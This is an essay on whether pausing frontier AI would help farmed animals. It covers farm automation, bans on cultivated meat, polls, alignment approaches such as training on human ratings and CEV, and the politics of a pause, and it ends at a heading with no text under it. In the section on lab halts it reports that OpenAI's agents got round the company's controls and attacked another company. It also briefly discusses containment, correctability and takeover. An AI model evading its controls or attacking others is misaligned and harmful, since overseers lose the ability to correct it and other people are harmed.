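AI could plausibly make farms better for animals. Bollard's examples include AudioT, which detects chickens' distress calls, and Smartguard, which prompts a sow to move when she is about to crush her piglets. Many farmers confine sows in crates too narrow to turn around in, mainly to prevent this, so a sensor that prevented it could remove the main excuse for the crates. Monitoring could also help inspectors enforce welfare laws and help companies check that their suppliers keep their promises.

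But farmers buy technology mainly to make money. Bollard notes that the meat industry quickly adopted antibiotics and mechanised slaughter but largely ignored inventions that mainly benefited animals, such as sexing eggs before they hatch so that hatcheries needn't kill male chicks. He found far more AI products for raising output than for improving welfare. A Microsoft system helped a shrimp producer raise its output per acre by 50 per cent, presumably by packing the shrimps more closely.

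Sensors that make chickens less likely to die of disease can also allow farmers to give them less room. EU law normally limits chicken farmers to 33 kilograms of live birds per square metre, but allows up to 42 on farms that control the air well and keep death rates low. A monitoring system that prevents deaths can therefore help a farmer qualify to keep up to 27 per cent more birds in the same shed.

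A rough calculation shows how these effects might combine. Suppose AI makes chicken 5 per cent cheaper, and people buy 0.7 per cent more chicken for each 1 per cent fall in price. Farmers then raise 3.5 per cent more chickens. If each chicken suffers 10 per cent less, total suffering falls by about 7 per cent (1.035 × 0.9 = 0.93). If crowding makes each one suffer 10 per cent more, the total rises by about 14 per cent. The price matters less here than how farmers treat the birds, so whether the technology helps could depend on laws on space and breeding. Consumption would matter more if AI made meat so cheap, or people so rich, that they ate twice as much.

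More capable AI could speed this up. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* warns that AGI aimed at efficiency could spread advanced livestock management to millions of farms before advocates had time to respond. Farms would first need to install sensors and machinery, which takes time and money. But once a shed has cameras and automatic controls, its owner can use a software update to change how the animals are treated.

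### Laws that could keep farms open

The obsolescence argument assumes that farms close when they stop paying. Governments can prevent that by supporting farmers or by blocking their competitors.

The US surplus purchases that worry Vaintrob and West support the industry by propping up prices when people buy less meat. Today these purchases are small compared with the whole market, and the food goes to places like food banks and schools, so they couldn't sustain an industry that had no customers. Cost normally keeps such a programme small, but AI might remove that limit. If buying all the unwanted meat would cost 1 per cent of national income now, it would cost only 0.1 per cent once AI had made the economy ten times as large, and voters might not think ending the purchases was worth an argument with farmers.

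Vaintrob and West think parts of US law are unusually likely to survive a transformation by AI, and they worry that well-meant international agreements protecting "historical practices" could preserve farming in something like its present form. However, they expect many such rules not to last. A programme that pays for animals nobody eats has few defenders apart from the people it pays, so a small, well-timed campaign might end it.

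Eight US states, home to about 75 million people, have banned the sale of cultivated meat. Five of the bans are permanent, while Indiana's and Texas's expire in 2027 and South Dakota's in 2031. Companies are challenging some of the bans in court. In March 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Florida's (WLRN's *Appeals court upholds Florida’s ban on lab-grown meat* (2026)). Upside Foods had argued that federal poultry law overrode the ban. The judges held that the law stops states from adding their own rules about ingredients and how processing plants are run, but not from banning the finished product (National Law Review's *11th Circuit Holds that Florida Ban on Cultivated Meat Not Preempted* (2026)). The plaintiffs in a case against the Texas ban argue instead that the state is discriminating against businesses from elsewhere. A judge has let the case continue but left the ban in force in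 the meantime (FOX 7 Austin's *Challenge to Texas lab-grown meat ban can move forward, federal judge says* (2026)).

In Europe, Italy and Hungary have banned cultivated meat. An EU-wide block wouldn't need a new law, because member states vote on each product after its safety assessment, and four countries with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can stop its approval. A commenter on McKay's essay noted that Italy, Hungary, Romania, France and Austria would be enough. Another commenter doubted that the EU could protect a more expensive and more polluting industry for decades, and expected it to subsidise farmers instead until few people wanted to work in factory farms. Britain will keep its own safety assessments under a new agreement with the EU (Astley, 2026, *EU-UK reset agreement grants exemption for cultivated meat and precision fermentation*), so it could approve products that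 the EU rejects.

A ban on cultivated meat is easier to keep while the meat is expensive and hardly anyone has tasted it. If it became cheap in California, people in Florida, where it is banned, would pay more for chicken than they had to, and the state would miss out on the factories. That pressure might be enough to end the bans, if the law can still change by then.

### Which of these technologies a pause would reach

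A pause on frontier training would affect some of this technology much more than the rest. The table assumes that the pause would be like the one PauseAI proposes, which exempts narrow AI, and that people could keep using the general models they already have.

| Technology | Likely effect of a pause |
| --- | --- |
| Farm microphones, cameras and automatic controls | Almost none |
| Models that choose experiments or simulate cells | Almost none |
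| Protein-design models such as AlphaFold | Little or none, as they are narrow tools |
| General models that write code, plan experiments and prepare applications | Existing ones stay available but stop improving |
| Laboratories run largely by AI | Slower progress, because they depend on better general models |
| AI that designs and builds factories quickly, or makes everyone much richer | Delayed at least until the pause ends |

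A pause would therefore give farmed animals little relief from the worst existing uses of AI. An advocate who mainly fears crowded, automated sheds would do better to campaign for limits on crowding. A pause would still delay the more drastic intensification that AGI might bring.

A pause would probably do little harm to cultivated meat in the first few years. Its researchers need data more than better models, and they could collect data during a pause. They might be worse off under the Sanders and Casar bill, which would temporarily stop anyone from fine-tuning the largest models, including on data about animal cells. A long pause would set the field back more, because it would delay AI that could run whole laboratories and help build thousands of tanks.

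These differences affect q, the share of animal suffering that transformative AI would be expected to remove. If we take McKay's 11 per cent as the chance that AI ends animal farming, and assume a 50 per cent chance that it instead makes farming 20 per cent worse, then q for farmed animals is 0.11 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.01. The delay from a pause would then do them almost no harm. Someone as sure as Reardon would put q at about 0.99. But if specialised tools would bring a third of that relief on the same schedule anyway, only 0.66 depends on frontier AI and counts towards the harm from delay.

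A pause would also make McKay's analysis more relevant. Dickens's criticism of it is strongest if superintelligence follows AGI within a year or two, because the regulators and lobbyists McKay discusses would then matter only briefly. They might matter for decades if a pause held AI at roughly its present level, or just after AGI as Bostrom suggests.

McKay worries that AI will make people richer before cultivated meat is widely available, so that they buy more ordinary meat and farming becomes harder to displace. She also thinks shoppers might reject cultivated meat if it becomes common before they trust it. A pause could help by giving regulators time to work through applications and people time to get used to the food while the economy changed more slowly. Britain's Food Standards Agency, for instance, has extended its programme for working out the rules on cultivated products until March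 2028 (*Cell-Cultivated Products Sandbox extended by a year*).

A pause would also give opponents of cultivated meat more time. More states could pass bans, and more companies could run out of money before they had anything to sell. Rethink Priorities advises funders who believe in cultivated meat to prevent further bans whether or not they expect AI to help. A pause would make that advice more urgent, because a permanent ban passed in the first year of the pause could still be in force when the pause ended.

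## Whether extra time would improve the values and methods that shape AI

New bans on cultivated meat could make things worse for animals during a pause, but supporters of a pause expect other things to improve. People might come to care more about animals and then build AI with better values. Researchers might also find alignment methods that are kinder to animals than today's. If neither happened, a pause could still reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but human control would be no better for animals than it would have been without the pause.

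### What people eat and what they tell pollsters

In 1999, 6 per cent of American adults told Gallup that they were vegetarian. In July 2026, 5 per cent did, according to Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026). The figure was between 4 and 6 per cent in all six polls. Vegans made up 2 per cent in both 2012 and 2026. A poll of 1,200 people can easily miss a rise of one point, but a large change would have shown up. A Harris Poll in Vegan Journal (2026) also found that about 5 per cent of American adults never eat meat, fish or poultry.

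People can change an ingrained habit within 25 years. Gallup found that the share of Americans who had smoked in the past week fell from 28 per cent in July 2001 to 11 per cent in July 2026. But smokers had a strong selfish reason to quit, and governments taxed cigarettes and banned smoking in many public places. Nobody has tried similar measures on that scale to reduce meat eating.

Among adults under 35, 8 per cent are vegetarian, compared with 3 per cent of those aged 55 or over. If the younger group kept to the diet, the overall share would slowly rise as older people died. However, the groups are small, and if young people have long been more likely to be vegetarian, the flat overall share suggests many give up the diet later.

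People's stated attitudes look much more favourable to animals. In October 2017 Sentience Institute, a think tank, surveyed 1,094 American adults and found that 49 per cent supported a ban on factory farming, 47 per cent a ban on slaughterhouses and 33 per cent a ban on all animal farming (Rethink Priorities, *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*). By 2021 support for a ban was 52.7 per cent for factory farming and 38.8 per cent for all animal farming, but Sentience Institute found no statistically significant change in overall opposition to animal farming between those years. Fewer people named animal farming as one of the most important social issues in 2019 than in 2017, and the number was no higher in 2020 (Sentience Institute's third survey). *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2025* (Anthis and Ladak, 2026) provides public data from later rounds,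 which can be used to test for a longer trend.

These answers also depend heavily on how the pollster asks. Faunalytics' *Looking Closer At U.S. Attitudes Toward Factory Farming* describes a survey of 700 people in which 20 per cent supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Among those who also had to explain their reasoning, only 8 per cent did. In a larger survey, support was nearly 16 per cent. Some people who supported a ban in the 2017 survey may not have considered how it would affect what they eat, since almost everyone in that survey also agreed that eating animals is a personal choice.

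### Cages, laws and backlash

Progress has been clearest in how farmers keep hens. About 14 per cent of American laying hens lived outside cages in 2016 and about 40 per cent in 2024, mostly because campaigners won promises from food companies and several states passed laws. The EU banned the barest battery cages from 2012, though farmers may still use larger ones. More than 60 per cent of Californian voters supported a law against crates for pregnant sows, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in 2023.

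The meat industry and its allies have fought back. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would override laws like California's. In 2021, the European Commission promised to propose by the end of 2023 an end to cages for many farmed animals, but it missed the deadline. The bans on cultivated meat are part of the same backlash.

The table shows what five or ten more years would bring if recent rates continued. The last row uses the OECD and FAO projection for 2034 from the previous section.

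| Measure | Recent or projected change | Five years | Ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Americans who are vegetarian | 6% in 1999, 5% in 2026 | About 0 points | About 0 points |
| Americans who would ban factory farming | 49% in 2017, 52.7% in 2021 | +5 points, if the rise is real | +9 points, if the rise is real |
| American hens outside cages | 14% in 2016, 40% in 2024 | +16 points | +33 points |
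| Poultry that people eat worldwide | 21% more by 2034 | About +10% | About +21% |

The United States has roughly 300 million laying hens, so a 33-point rise in the cage-free share would take about 100 million of them out of cages. Over the same ten years, projected growth in world poultry production would add about 15 billion chickens to the number killed each year. Because chickens raised for meat live only briefly, roughly 1.7 billion more would be alive at any time, or 17 for each American hen that leaves a cage. This compares reforms in one country with growth worldwide, and other countries are reforming too. Still, total suffering could grow during a pause even if people became kinder to each animal.

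Younger people are more concerned about farmed animals, which offers some hope, but generational change would take a long time to make a difference. In a 2023 poll for the ASPCA, an American animal charity, 78.4 per cent of people under 30 were concerned about the welfare of farmed animals, compared with 66.7 per cent of older people (ASPCA's *Research and Surveys on Food & Farming Systems*). In ten years, about 15 per cent of American adults will be people who are children today. If they are as concerned as today's under-30s and replace people with the older group's views, the share of adults who are concerned would rise by 0.15 × 11.7, or less than two percentage points.

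Projections like these assume steady change, but reform often comes in bursts. The cage-free share was low for years, then rose quickly after many companies promised to go cage-free. A decade-long pause could include another burst of reform, or a series of laws that set reform back.

### Where concern for animals stops

The best-known argument for expecting moral progress comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. He argues that people once cared only about their family and tribe, then about their nation, and later, at least in principle, about all humans. They gave up each boundary because it was arbitrary. Singer thinks the boundary around the human species is just as arbitrary, so the moral circle should grow to include every being whose welfare people can affect.

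Masterson, in *What success looks like for animals*, thinks this growth has already begun, and notes that in January 2025 about 25.8 million people took part in Veganuary, a campaign to eat vegan food for the month. But participants may not keep eating vegan food afterward, and the American polls show no lasting change in diet.

The moral circle also grows unevenly. Many people who would be horrified to eat a dog never think about the fish on their plate. American federal law requires slaughterhouses to stun cattle, pigs and sheep, but the government doesn't apply the law to chickens, and the law doesn't cover fish. Concern that reaches only large mammals misses nearly all farmed animals. People slaughter roughly 300 million cattle a year, which is less than half a per cent of the land animals they slaughter. If everyone who eats beef switched to chicken, the kind of change Jo_ warns about,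 people would kill about 40 billion more chickens a year.

People can sometimes come to care about animals very unlike themselves, such as octopuses. After the Spanish company Nueva Pescanova announced plans for an octopus farm, researchers surveyed 14,131 adults in Britain and 13 EU countries. About half supported a national ban on intensive octopus farming and fewer than one in five opposed it, Masterson reports. Messages about what octopuses can feel persuaded people most. In 2024 California banned such farms, in a law that mentions octopuses' intelligence. But octopuses had been the subject of a famous documentary, few people eat them regularly, and no large industry depended on farming them. Shrimps and farmed insects lack these advantages.

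Jo_ therefore doubts that widening the moral circle reliably helps animals. Narrower norms, such as one against caging animals, may be more robust because their effects are easier to predict. A few extra years might be enough to establish such a norm in some countries, even if that's far too little time to make people care about mites.

Moral attitudes may also depend on economics. Masterson points out that British support for abolishing slavery was strongly linked to the growth of manufacturing, because industrialists depended less on income from slavery. If people will object to factory farms only once good substitutes are cheap, a pause could delay their objections by delaying those substitutes. But some tools that might speed up moral change don't need new frontier models. Project CETI already uses machine learning to study how sperm whales communicate, and advocates can already use AI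 to tailor their messages. In a 2024 trial, people trained in compassion still reported more moral concern for animals three months later. They may have been reporting what they thought the researchers hoped to hear, but advocates could test such training more widely during a pause.

### Why slower alignment methods might be kinder

When a company trains a model on human ratings, people compare several answers to the same request. A second model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and the company adjusts the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Suppose someone asks for dinner ideas and the main model adds a remark about how farmers treat chickens. Many raters would rank that answer lower, so the model would learn to leave out such remarks.

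Dickens places alignment methods on a spectrum from making AI do whatever its users want at that moment to giving it a general respect for the preferences of other beings. He expects methods closer to general respect to be better for animals. The table gives his guesses for some kinds of research.

| Research | How it might affect animals | Dickens's guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on human ratings | Users may train concern for animals out of the model | Bad |
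| Mathematical and conceptual theory of alignment | A general principle of respect may include animals | Good |
| Cooperation among many agents | Animals benefit if they count as agents | Good |
| Written values and model character | Animals are easy to add, but the values may not last | Somewhat good |
| Monitoring and containing AI | People gain time to find deeper methods | Neutral |
| Using AI to solve alignment | Nobody knows what solution AI would find | Unclear |

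His case for theory rests on two intuitions. He thinks solving alignment will take a lot of theoretical work, which AI companies do little of. He also thinks a proper theory would have to describe what it means to care about a being's welfare or respect its preferences, and that such a description would naturally cover animals. But he doubts that theorists can finish in time at the current pace, and a pause would give them more time.

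Dickens isn't an alignment researcher and says his classification might not be very good. He gives today's research programmes a combined chance of less than 5 per cent of solving alignment, so the differences between them may not matter. If he's right, a pause would need to be long enough for somebody to invent new programmes, and he thinks we can't answer which of those would be good for animals.

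His second intuition also has a gap, because a theory could explain perfectly how to respect preferences and still leave somebody to decide whose preferences count. The designers could enter "all sentient beings", "all humans" or "our shareholders", and the mathematics might work equally well with any of them. Part of the theory he favours is also about making AI accept correction from the people in charge, which would help animals only if those people wanted it to. A pause might therefore produce a safer method that is no better for animals.

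### What people would want after more thought

The most famous attempt to choose good values for a superintelligence is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains the idea with the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the fridge contains only lemonade. Someone who brings the lemonade is acting on what the friend would want if the friend knew what was in the fridge.

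An AI using CEV would predict what each person alive would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better, and it would act where those wishes match. For example, it would protect people's lives because nearly everybody would still want to stay alive, but it would leave the choice of pizza toppings alone because people would probably still disagree about it.

Dickens's main evidence that these wishes would include concern for animals is that people who study ethics are more critical of eating them. In a 2020 survey, 45 per cent of philosophers and 57 per cent of applied ethicists thought it was wrong, compared with 13 per cent of the general population (*Which is better for sentient beings*). But people who already care about animals may be more likely to study ethics. An earlier survey found that ethicists condemned eating meat far more often than other academics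 but ate it about as often. Dickens thinks more reflection would bring their behaviour into line with their beliefs. He admits they might instead stop believing that cruelty to animals is wrong, but considers this unlikely.

CEV might protect animals even if most people remained indifferent, because it may give strong preferences more weight than weak ones. Suppose 5 per cent of people strongly oppose harming animals, while the other 95 per cent mildly prefer to allow it. If the AI adds up the strength of everyone's preferences, the minority wins if its members care, on average, more than 19 times as much as the majority. Arbital argues that few people would gain much from hurting animals once superintelligence exists, so a small group of strong opponents should be able to prevent it.

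That seems plausible for factory farms, if people can have equally good meat without them. It's less convincing for wild animals, because many people love wilderness and might strongly oppose changing it. Giving weight to strong preferences is also dangerous. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's point that under one bargaining rule, people who truly wanted to create a hell for others could demand control of the whole future in return for not creating it. If that hell were a hundred times as bad as the best future is good, 1 per cent of the population could make this demand successfully.

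CEV also wouldn't be ready after a short pause. Arbital calls it far too difficult for anyone's first superhuman AI, and says that if AGI is at most twenty years away, developers should aim for an AI that carries out one limited task. By that standard, even a ten-year pause might end long before anyone could use CEV safely. A limited AI could give people the safety and time to work on CEV afterwards.

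### Giving animals a say

CEV counts animals only as much as people would care about them after reflection, which Adrià Moret thinks is unjust. If it counted only the wishes of an AI company's chief executive, or only those of men, those people might be generous, but nobody else would want to depend on their generosity. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret argues that animals and digital minds would be in the same position under CEV, with more reason to worry, given how people already treat animals.

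He proposes directly counting the wishes of every being with a realistic chance of being sentient. For example, the AI would build a detailed model of a squirrel's mind and work out what the squirrel would want if it could know and understand more. The AI would improve only the model, not the squirrel itself.

Under Moret's rule, future beings would count once they existed. Those who already exist would decide which new beings to create, knowing that the newcomers would then have a say too. People might still want to take wild animals to another planet, but once the animals were there, their desire not to suffer would count against leaving them to starve. If the AI instead counted everyone who would exist after its actions, it could cheat by creating vast numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes and satisfying them.

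One worry is that a fox's wishes include killing rabbits. Moret replies that the rabbits' wishes would count too, and that a desire to escape extreme suffering is about as strong as a desire can be. A harder problem is how much weight each animal should get. A commenter on *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* asked whether an ant would count as much as a person. There are more than a billion soil arthropods for every human, so if each had an equal say, humans, dogs and chickens would have almost no influence. The designers could give less weight to beings that probably feel less, but that is exactly the kind of moral judgement CEV is meant to avoid. It's also unclear what it would mean for a mite to know more while remaining a mite.

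A defender of ordinary CEV can also argue that it's a bargain among the people who could otherwise fight over AI, and that those who care about animals bring that concern with them. Moret answers that fairness isn't owed only to the powerful, since CEV already includes young children and people who have never heard of AI.

Moret doesn't recommend trying to build his version of CEV. A small mistake in an AI that cares about digital minds could lead it to create huge numbers of them without noticing that they suffer. Trying to include animals could provoke a backlash that leaves them worse off than ordinary CEV would. A pause would help with the backlash only if public attitudes improved in the meantime, so better methods may depend on better values.

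### AI with its own ethics or AI that accepts correction

An AI that acts on its own ethics can refuse a cruel order, but nobody can fix its ethics if they are wrong. An AI that accepts correction leaves people free to change their minds, though they may not. In *Which is better for sentient beings*, Dickens rates a correctable AI slightly below coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He thinks a correctable AI would give people time to realise that all sentient beings matter, but he doesn't fully trust them to do so.

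The choice affects what a pause could achieve. If developers are going to lock in whatever values people hold at the time, any improvement in attitudes before then is valuable. If the AI will stay correctable, attitudes can keep improving after it arrives, so there's less reason to wait, as long as the people in control keep listening to everyone else. Under CEV, today's attitudes hardly matter, and a pause helps mostly by giving researchers time to make the method work.

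Dickens suggests a mixture, in which an AI has a few fixed principles and accepts correction on everything else. Developers would still have to get those principles right the first time.

### Whether delay could make AI's values worse

AI's values may also be unusually good for animals now, and could get worse. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you’re AI-pilled?* describes today's models as remarkably favourable to animal welfare. Jo_ concludes that it may be easier to make their values worse than better.

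The essay's concern about annoying customers becomes more serious as AI does more for them. Few people notice a chatbot's views on animals while it only answers questions, but they would notice if an AI assistant that did their shopping kept objecting to buying chicken. Companies train their models to stay neutral on most controversial subjects, but the essay argues that eating meat is different because so many people see it as obviously fine. A company could therefore train its models to say that it is fine. Later models would learn from text those models wrote, so the indifference to animals could spread even after the company changed its mind.

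A pause on frontier training wouldn't necessarily remove this pressure. Companies would still compete for customers with their existing models, and they could keep fine-tuning them unless the rules banned that too. Several years of complaints might then shape the models that developers started from when the pause ended, though the outcome would also depend on who those developers were.

How much animals could lose from a pause depends on whether the values of today's models carry over to transformative AI. Suppose, for illustration, that those values would have a 60 per cent chance of being good for animals if they did carry over, and that each year of a pause brings a 5 per cent chance that companies train concern for animals out of the models. After five years, the 60 per cent chance would fall to 46 per cent. If there's only a 10 per cent chance that the values carry over, the pause lowers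 the overall chance of a good outcome for animals by about 1.4 percentage points. If the pause also makes it 5 points more likely that a deep solution to alignment replaces today's methods, the overall chance rises by 1.5 points on Dickens's figures (80 per cent with a deep solution and 50 per cent with today's methods), and the two effects nearly cancel.

If the chance of carrying over is 50 per cent, the loss is almost 7 points and delay looks much worse. So the more confident advocates are that their work on the values of current models will last, the more they have to lose if companies undo it during a pause. This matters less to Dickens, who thinks it extremely unlikely that a constitution written for today's models will determine a superintelligence's actual goals. *A list of feasible transformative AI x animals interventions* also identifies the survival of human values in transformative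 AI as a weak point.

Customers will complain about preachy AI with or without a pause. Rushing ahead protects today's favourable values only if transformative AI arrives before the complaints have much effect and developers can make it keep those values. If they can't yet do that, a pause wouldn't miss a chance to preserve them.

### How lock-in raises the stakes

Suppose each year of a five-year pause makes it half a percentage point more likely that animals avoid a bad future, for 2.5 points in total. Under the earlier break-even formula with q = 0.5, the delay adds 2.5 years' worth of present suffering. If people would correct bad values after ten years anyway, the improvement prevents only a quarter of a year's worth, so the pause does more harm than good. If AI would lock those values in for a thousand years, the improvement prevents 25 years' worth. But if attitudes or methods got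 worse at the same rate during the pause, it would add 25 years' worth to the 2.5 from the delay.

Lock-in makes the direction of change matter much more than its speed, and that direction depends on what an AI would copy. If AI had locked in the American diet of 1999, animals would have lost almost nothing compared with locking in today's diet. Locking in that year's rules for keeping hens would have left hundreds of millions of birds worse off, while locking in its rules on cultivated meat would have prevented the state bans that came later.

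Some principles may be safer to fix early than others. The "AI-pilled" essay suggests that AI should seriously consider whether animals matter morally, a principle many people could accept and few would later regret. It wouldn't guarantee a good outcome for fish or insects, but it would leave room for later discoveries about them. Advocates could ask companies to adopt it now, without waiting for the public to stop eating meat.

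## Whether advocates could bring about a pause, and its side effects

In the inequality, p is the amount by which a campaign raises the probability of a pause. It can be much smaller than the total probability of a pause. If a pause is 30 per cent likely without the campaign and 31 per cent likely with it, p is 0.01. A pause that governments would impose anyway, perhaps after an AI disaster, adds nothing to p, however much it helps animals.

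### The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It says this came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that it says no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable.

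Campaigners can't claim much credit for either halt. OpenAI stopped after its agents got round its controls and attacked another company over the summer, and Anthropic set its own terms, which outsiders can't easily check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and that the company kept releasing new models in the meantime. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already told investors about one of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

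A halt at one company may not delay transformative AI. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival could soon reach the same point. A six-week halt at Anthropic therefore means almost no extra factory farming and almost no extra time to improve AI's values.

The halts make a wider pause easier to imagine, because two of the richest companies in the industry stopped some of their most important work and survived. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If governments enforced such a rule, it could become a conditional pause, though OpenAI still wants to keep building smarter AI.

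### Washington and Beijing

Democrats will control both houses of the US Congress from January 2027. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. The Sanders and Casar bill would go furthest, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for the worst offenders (Wilkins, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, 2026).

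Narrower bills may have a better chance. The FRONTIER Act, which has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist.

President Trump can veto any of these, and Congress would need two thirds of both houses to override him. In September he and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord that relies mainly on voluntary measures. Sanders still thinks Trump may be open to persuasion because, as he told NPR, "he changes his mind every day" (McQue 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). If campaigners have to wait for another president, they will wait until January 2029, which is too late if the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton is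 right that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*).

A global pause would also need China's cooperation. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. But it didn't call for slowing down, as jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence*. Trump met Xi Jinping a few days later and said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". American officials mentioned only one specific point, that humans must stay involved in military decisions, and neither government put it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

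Senior Chinese AI figures have since rejected the American executives' calls for a slowdown. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI strategy (Free Press Journal, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. That overlaps a little with Khanna's plan, so a joint limit on self-improving AI seems less far-fetched than the treaty PauseAI wants. The treaty looks unlikely in the next few years, but this forecast is uncertain because American politics on AI changed so much in 2026.

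### What the polls measure

In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center asked Americans about the pace of AI development, and 64 per cent said it was "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control.

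None of those questions was about a pause. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want better testing or higher taxes on data centres rather than a pause. Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about a pause on some AI research in April 2023, and estimated that 51 per cent of the public would support one and 25 per cent would oppose it. YouGov found 58 to 61 per cent support around the same time, using slightly different wording. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for such a ban, and it is easy to agree with "until it is proven safe" when the question lists no drawbacks.

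Animal campaigners have seen support like this in polls shrink when people vote. Nearly half of Americans backed a ban on slaughterhouses in the 2017 Sentience Institute survey, but only a little over a third of Denver's voters did in 2024, and in Sonoma County, California, about 15 per cent voted to ban large animal farms. Opponents of these bans campaigned on jobs and food prices. Opponents of a pause would make similar arguments, with far more money. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million.

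The data-centre measures are better evidence in one respect, because people actually voted for them. But a voter worried about local electricity bills might be happy for the same data centre to be built in another state.

### Whether protest and lobbying change policy

It's hard to tell whether a protest changes opinion, because people protest most where opinion is already changing. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) addresses this problem by comparing places where it rained during the Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009 with places where it stayed dry. Rain reduces turnout regardless of local political views. Where it stayed dry, the movement grew stronger, members of Congress voted more conservatively, and Republicans won more votes in 2010, with more than one extra vote for each extra protester.

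Tactics also matter. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in counties near non-violent civil rights protests, while violent protests probably pushed white voters towards the Republicans. Both studies are about mass movements that align naturally with one party. Pause groups are far smaller and need votes from both parties.

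Lobbying can work on a smaller budget. In a New Hampshire experiment, Daniel Bergan had a group's supporters email randomly chosen legislators about a smoke-free workplace bill, and those legislators became more likely to vote for it. Karam Kang's study of American energy policy (2016) is closer to the pause case. She found that lobbying hardly changed a policy's chance of becoming law, but the average return was still over 130 per cent because the policies were worth so much. A pause campaign likewise has a tiny p but an enormous stake. However, unlike the energy companies, which knew which laws would make them money, animal advocates don't know for certain that G is positive.

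The closest precedent may be the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. A group called Irreplaceable has used it as the model for a campaign, with a seven-figure budget, to halt all frontier AI development, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Freeze campaigners won ballot measures in most of the states that voted on a freeze in 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a resolution supporting it in 1983. But President Reagan opposed the freeze, the Senate rejected it, and it never happened.

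Four years later Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles, and historians still argue about how much the campaign contributed. If a pause campaign had a similar result, it might win safety tests or a limit on self-improving AI. That would do very little for an advocate who wants time for people's attitudes to animals to improve, though it might still help a lot if their main goal is to prevent an AI takeover.

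### Earlier restraints on technology

Scientists have paused research over safety concerns before. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they understood the dangers. Researchers largely complied. At Asilomar, California, in February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years.

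That moratorium resembles the halts at OpenAI and Anthropic more than a victory for outside campaigners, because the people doing the work called it themselves. It was also much easier to arrange, because the field was small and depended mostly on public grants, and no company yet earned billions from it. Researchers could make an experiment safer by changing the bacteria, but nobody knows of an equivalent precaution for a superintelligence.

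Restraint on human cloning has lasted longer. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning to produce a child, and no one has credibly shown that they've cloned one. The bans faced little pressure because hardly anybody wanted a cloned child and cloning offers no obvious military advantage. Governments could also prohibit that single use while leaving most of biology alone. Frontier AI, by contrast, is useful to nearly every industry and army, and the same training run can produce both useful and dangerous abilities.

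Cloning bans protected people but barely affected animals. Companies clone cattle, horses and pets, and Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018. An AI treaty meant to protect people could easily leave animals unprotected too.

In *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026), Andrew Lensen, an AI researcher in New Zealand, compares the Montreal Protocol with the Paris Agreement. The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer, but industry had a clear alternative to the harmful chemicals, and acting cost much less than it does for climate change. The Paris Agreement has not held warming to 1.5°C. On this comparison, AI looks more like the climate case, because narrow AI could replace some of what general models do, but not the prospect of AI that does most jobs, which is what investors are paying for.

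### What animal advocates would add

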